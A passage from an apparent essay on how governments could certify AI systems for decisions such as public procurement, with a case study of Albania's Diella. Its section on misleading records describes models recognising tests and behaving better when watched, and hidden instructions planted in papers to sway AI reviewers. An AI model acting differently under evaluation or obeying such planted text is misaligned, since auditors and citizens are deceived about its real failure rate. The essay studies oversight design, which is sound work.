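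More variety helps a good deal. Suppose the 10,000 decisions cover 20 unrelated kinds of contract, with 500 of each, and failures are correlated only within a kind. Each group of 500 then gives about as much evidence as 83 independent decisions, and all 20 groups give about as much as 1,670. So a judge should check how many different situations an AI has faced before counting its decisions. Human officials who trained together also share blind spots, but they differ much more than copies of one model do.

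### New versions

Suppliers also replace their models often. If the city awards 200 repair contracts a month, 3,000 awards take 15 months. A supplier that releases a new version every six months will have at most 1,200 awards for each version, so the upper limit will be at least 0.25% even if all the awards were good.

A new version of an AI usually resembles the old one, so the old record still has some value. A judge might count each old contract award as a fifth of a new one, so that 3,000 old awards count as 600, but the fraction is largely guesswork. Running the new version on the old contracts is a better check. If it picks the same winner in 2,900 of 3,000 cases, the auditors only have to examine the other 100. They still won't learn how it handles bids unlike any in the old files, and the supplier may have trained it on those files.

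The city could instead forbid updates for a year, but then it could not fix any fault it discovered until the year ended. Either way, a certificate should name the version it covers.

### How an AI's record can mislead

The arithmetic so far assumes that an AI behaves in the test as it will afterwards. It may not if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called test awareness. In an experiment published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness explained part of the improvement. In one experimental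 training run, the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved more in some tests. Both results suggest that a test score can make a model look better than it is, though neither shows that a model would deliberately pass an exam in order to gain power.

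Suppose an AI fails 2% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured failure rate will be 0.2%, and running more tests won't correct the error. Auditors can instead check a random sample of its real decisions afterwards, as long as the AI had no way to tell which ones they would pick. This requires the AI to make some real decisions before the evidence is complete, so someone has to be able to catch its mistakes.

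People will also change their behaviour once they know an AI is judging them. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers that told AI reviewers to give favourable reviews. A builder could hide similar text in a bid, or submit dozens of bids through shell companies to learn which wording wins. A trick that works on one copy of an AI works on all of them, whereas a briber has to corrupt commissions one at a time. The AI's results will therefore look better in the first year, before firms have learned the tricks, than in the third, so its certificate should expire.

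Putting the AI in charge also changes the conditions in ways that a trial on a tenth of the contracts can't reveal. Once it awards every contract, some of the firms it rejects will close, so nobody will find out whether they would have done the work better. The commissions it was supposed to outperform will no longer exist, and the officials who could take over again will retire. The supplier will also train new versions on the AI's own past choices.

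### Diella and Gjoni

Albania skipped all of these steps. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025) said that it would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Diella had no record in procurement. It had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026)).

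More than a year later, there is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) cites an investigation by the journalists' network BIRN, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the procurement agency, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that he knew of no public evidence that Diella had begun making decisions autonomously.

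Rama has given a more optimistic account. In a speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers, he said the country was at "an advanced stage" of moving the whole process to AI. Kashta's account is more believable, because her agency oversees procurement and her account better fits the government's own deadlines. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reports that Rama wants the reform finished in 2027. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has given the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*).

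In the same speech, Rama said that the responsible commission would still make the final decision, using the information Diella provides. This gives Diella much less power than Reuters described. Albania's Constitutional Court has since taken a similar view in rejecting a challenge by 39 opposition members of parliament (Radio Nacional, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026)). The court called Diella a platform without legal personality and held that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. It wrote that a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power (24 Ore, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026)). It also wants officials to be able to suspend such a system if someone may have tampered with its data. Two judges dissented and would have struck the decrees down (*Kushtetuesja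 rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026)).

So Diella has no governing authority in law. It could still acquire some in practice if busy commissions approve whatever it recommends. Outsiders could check this if Diella had to record its recommendation before the commission met, and if the commission judged a random share of tenders without seeing the recommendation.

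Even the choice of system is unsettled. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, gathered from public information and enquiries that the government's IT agency, AKSHI, would buy an AI other than Diella for procurement. If so, Diella's work as a chatbot doesn't count towards the new system's record. According to Brojka, the amended procurement law lets an AI help draft requests for bids, support digital auctions, freeze and unfreeze tenders when someone complains, and monitor contracts. These tasks don't include awarding contracts, and Brojka found no published assessment of why the government needs AI for them.

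She also warns that an AI trained on past tenders would learn to favour firms that won through hidden corruption. If auditors scored the AI by how often it agreed with past awards, they would also mark it correct whenever it chose a firm that had won through an undetected bribe.

AKSHI is under investigation. In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director (Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025)). Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that they had charged both leaders but had not yet indicted anyone. The case shows why anyone judging Diella could not rely only on records kept by the agency that runs it. It is not evidence that Diella works badly, because the suspect tenders do not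 include its development and El País found no sign that anyone had used the platform to break the rules.

In November 2026 Rama announced a second AI, Gjoni, which will handle various procurement processes alongside Diella (Albeu's *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni*). He said it would "soon appear", so it has no record either. According to Albeu, he also said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand, and he expects losing bidders to do so. Their checks would expose some mistakes but can't give a failure rate, because losers who had agreed with the winner to bid high wouldn't complain.

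No record can prove that an AI is "100% free of corruption" either, because even 3,000 tenders without corruption would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. A more modest claim could be tested. Rama says Albania holds thousands of procurements a year, so an AI could build up a useful number of cases fairly quickly. Freezing a tender after a complaint would be a good place to start, since the law specifies when it should happen and an auditor can check each case.

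### Granting power in stages

If Albania had started there, it could have extended the AI's power a little at a time and stopped when something went wrong. The table shows how a government might do this for contracts.

| What the AI may do | What a good result would prove | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Record its choice, which the commission doesn't see | Its choices are at least as good as the commission's | Nothing to undo |
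| Advise the commission | Officials use its advice well and catch its errors | Stop asking for advice |
| Award small contracts in a few districts, with a right of appeal | It copes with bidders who know that it decides | Commissions take back new awards |
| Award large contracts in half the districts | It copes with firms that have more to gain from fooling it | As above, but some signed contracts will stand |
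| Award all contracts | Nothing in advance | Rebuild the commissions |

Each stage tests something that the earlier stages didn't, so a long clean record at one stage doesn't make up for skipping the next. An AI with 3,000 excellent unseen choices has never faced a bidder trying to fool it. When the AI starts giving advice, officials who see its recommendations may stop reading the bids.

The government should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the power. Suppose it tolerates a failure rate of 1% and audits 500 random awards a year, so that it expects about five failures. If it withdraws the power at 11 or more, it has about a 1% chance of doing so by bad luck when the failure rate is still 1%, and about an 88% chance of catching an AI whose failure rate has risen to 3%. Without a threshold set in advance, officials who have staked their reputations on the AI can explain each failure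 away, much as Tetlock's experts did.

Withdrawing certification also works only if someone else can do the job. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by another vehicle. Traffic carried on because plenty of people could still drive. A government that has dismissed its commissions would find it much harder to switch an AI off, even after a bad audit. Keeping trained people in reserve uses up part of the savings that made the AI attractive.

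### The last step is always new

A sceptic can reply that stages only postpone the problem. Moving from half the districts to all of them removes the comparison group, and moving from contracts to taxes changes the job. However much evidence a government gathers beforehand, nobody has seen the AI use the power it is about to receive. Smaller steps make the old record a better guide, because each new situation is more like the last, but many small steps can still lead to a situation very unlike the first.

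For routine decisions, the government never has to hand every decision to the AI. If a lottery permanently leaves a tenth of contracts with human commissions, auditors keep a comparison and officials keep their skills. The commissions may decide those contracts less well than the AI would, but that seems worth accepting if the comparison lets auditors discover in time that the AI has become the worse of the two.

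Certifying an AI on its record doesn't work for powers that a government uses rarely. A country writes one national budget a year, so an AI would need 59 budgets without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, and it would go through many versions in that time. Using the AI in many countries would provide cases faster, but its mistakes would be correlated, and one blind spot could damage every country's finances in the same year.

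Human rulers have never met such a standard either. Voters might re-elect President X despite a 21% chance that X had held growth back, and it would be odd to demand near certainty only from an AI. But voters choose between X and a challenger for one country and one term, and a bad president eventually leaves office. A government that gives an AI control of the budget should at least keep the ability to take it back. If it gives an AI the power to start a war, it may never get the chance to take that power back, and no country could collect even ten cases beforehand to judge the AI on.
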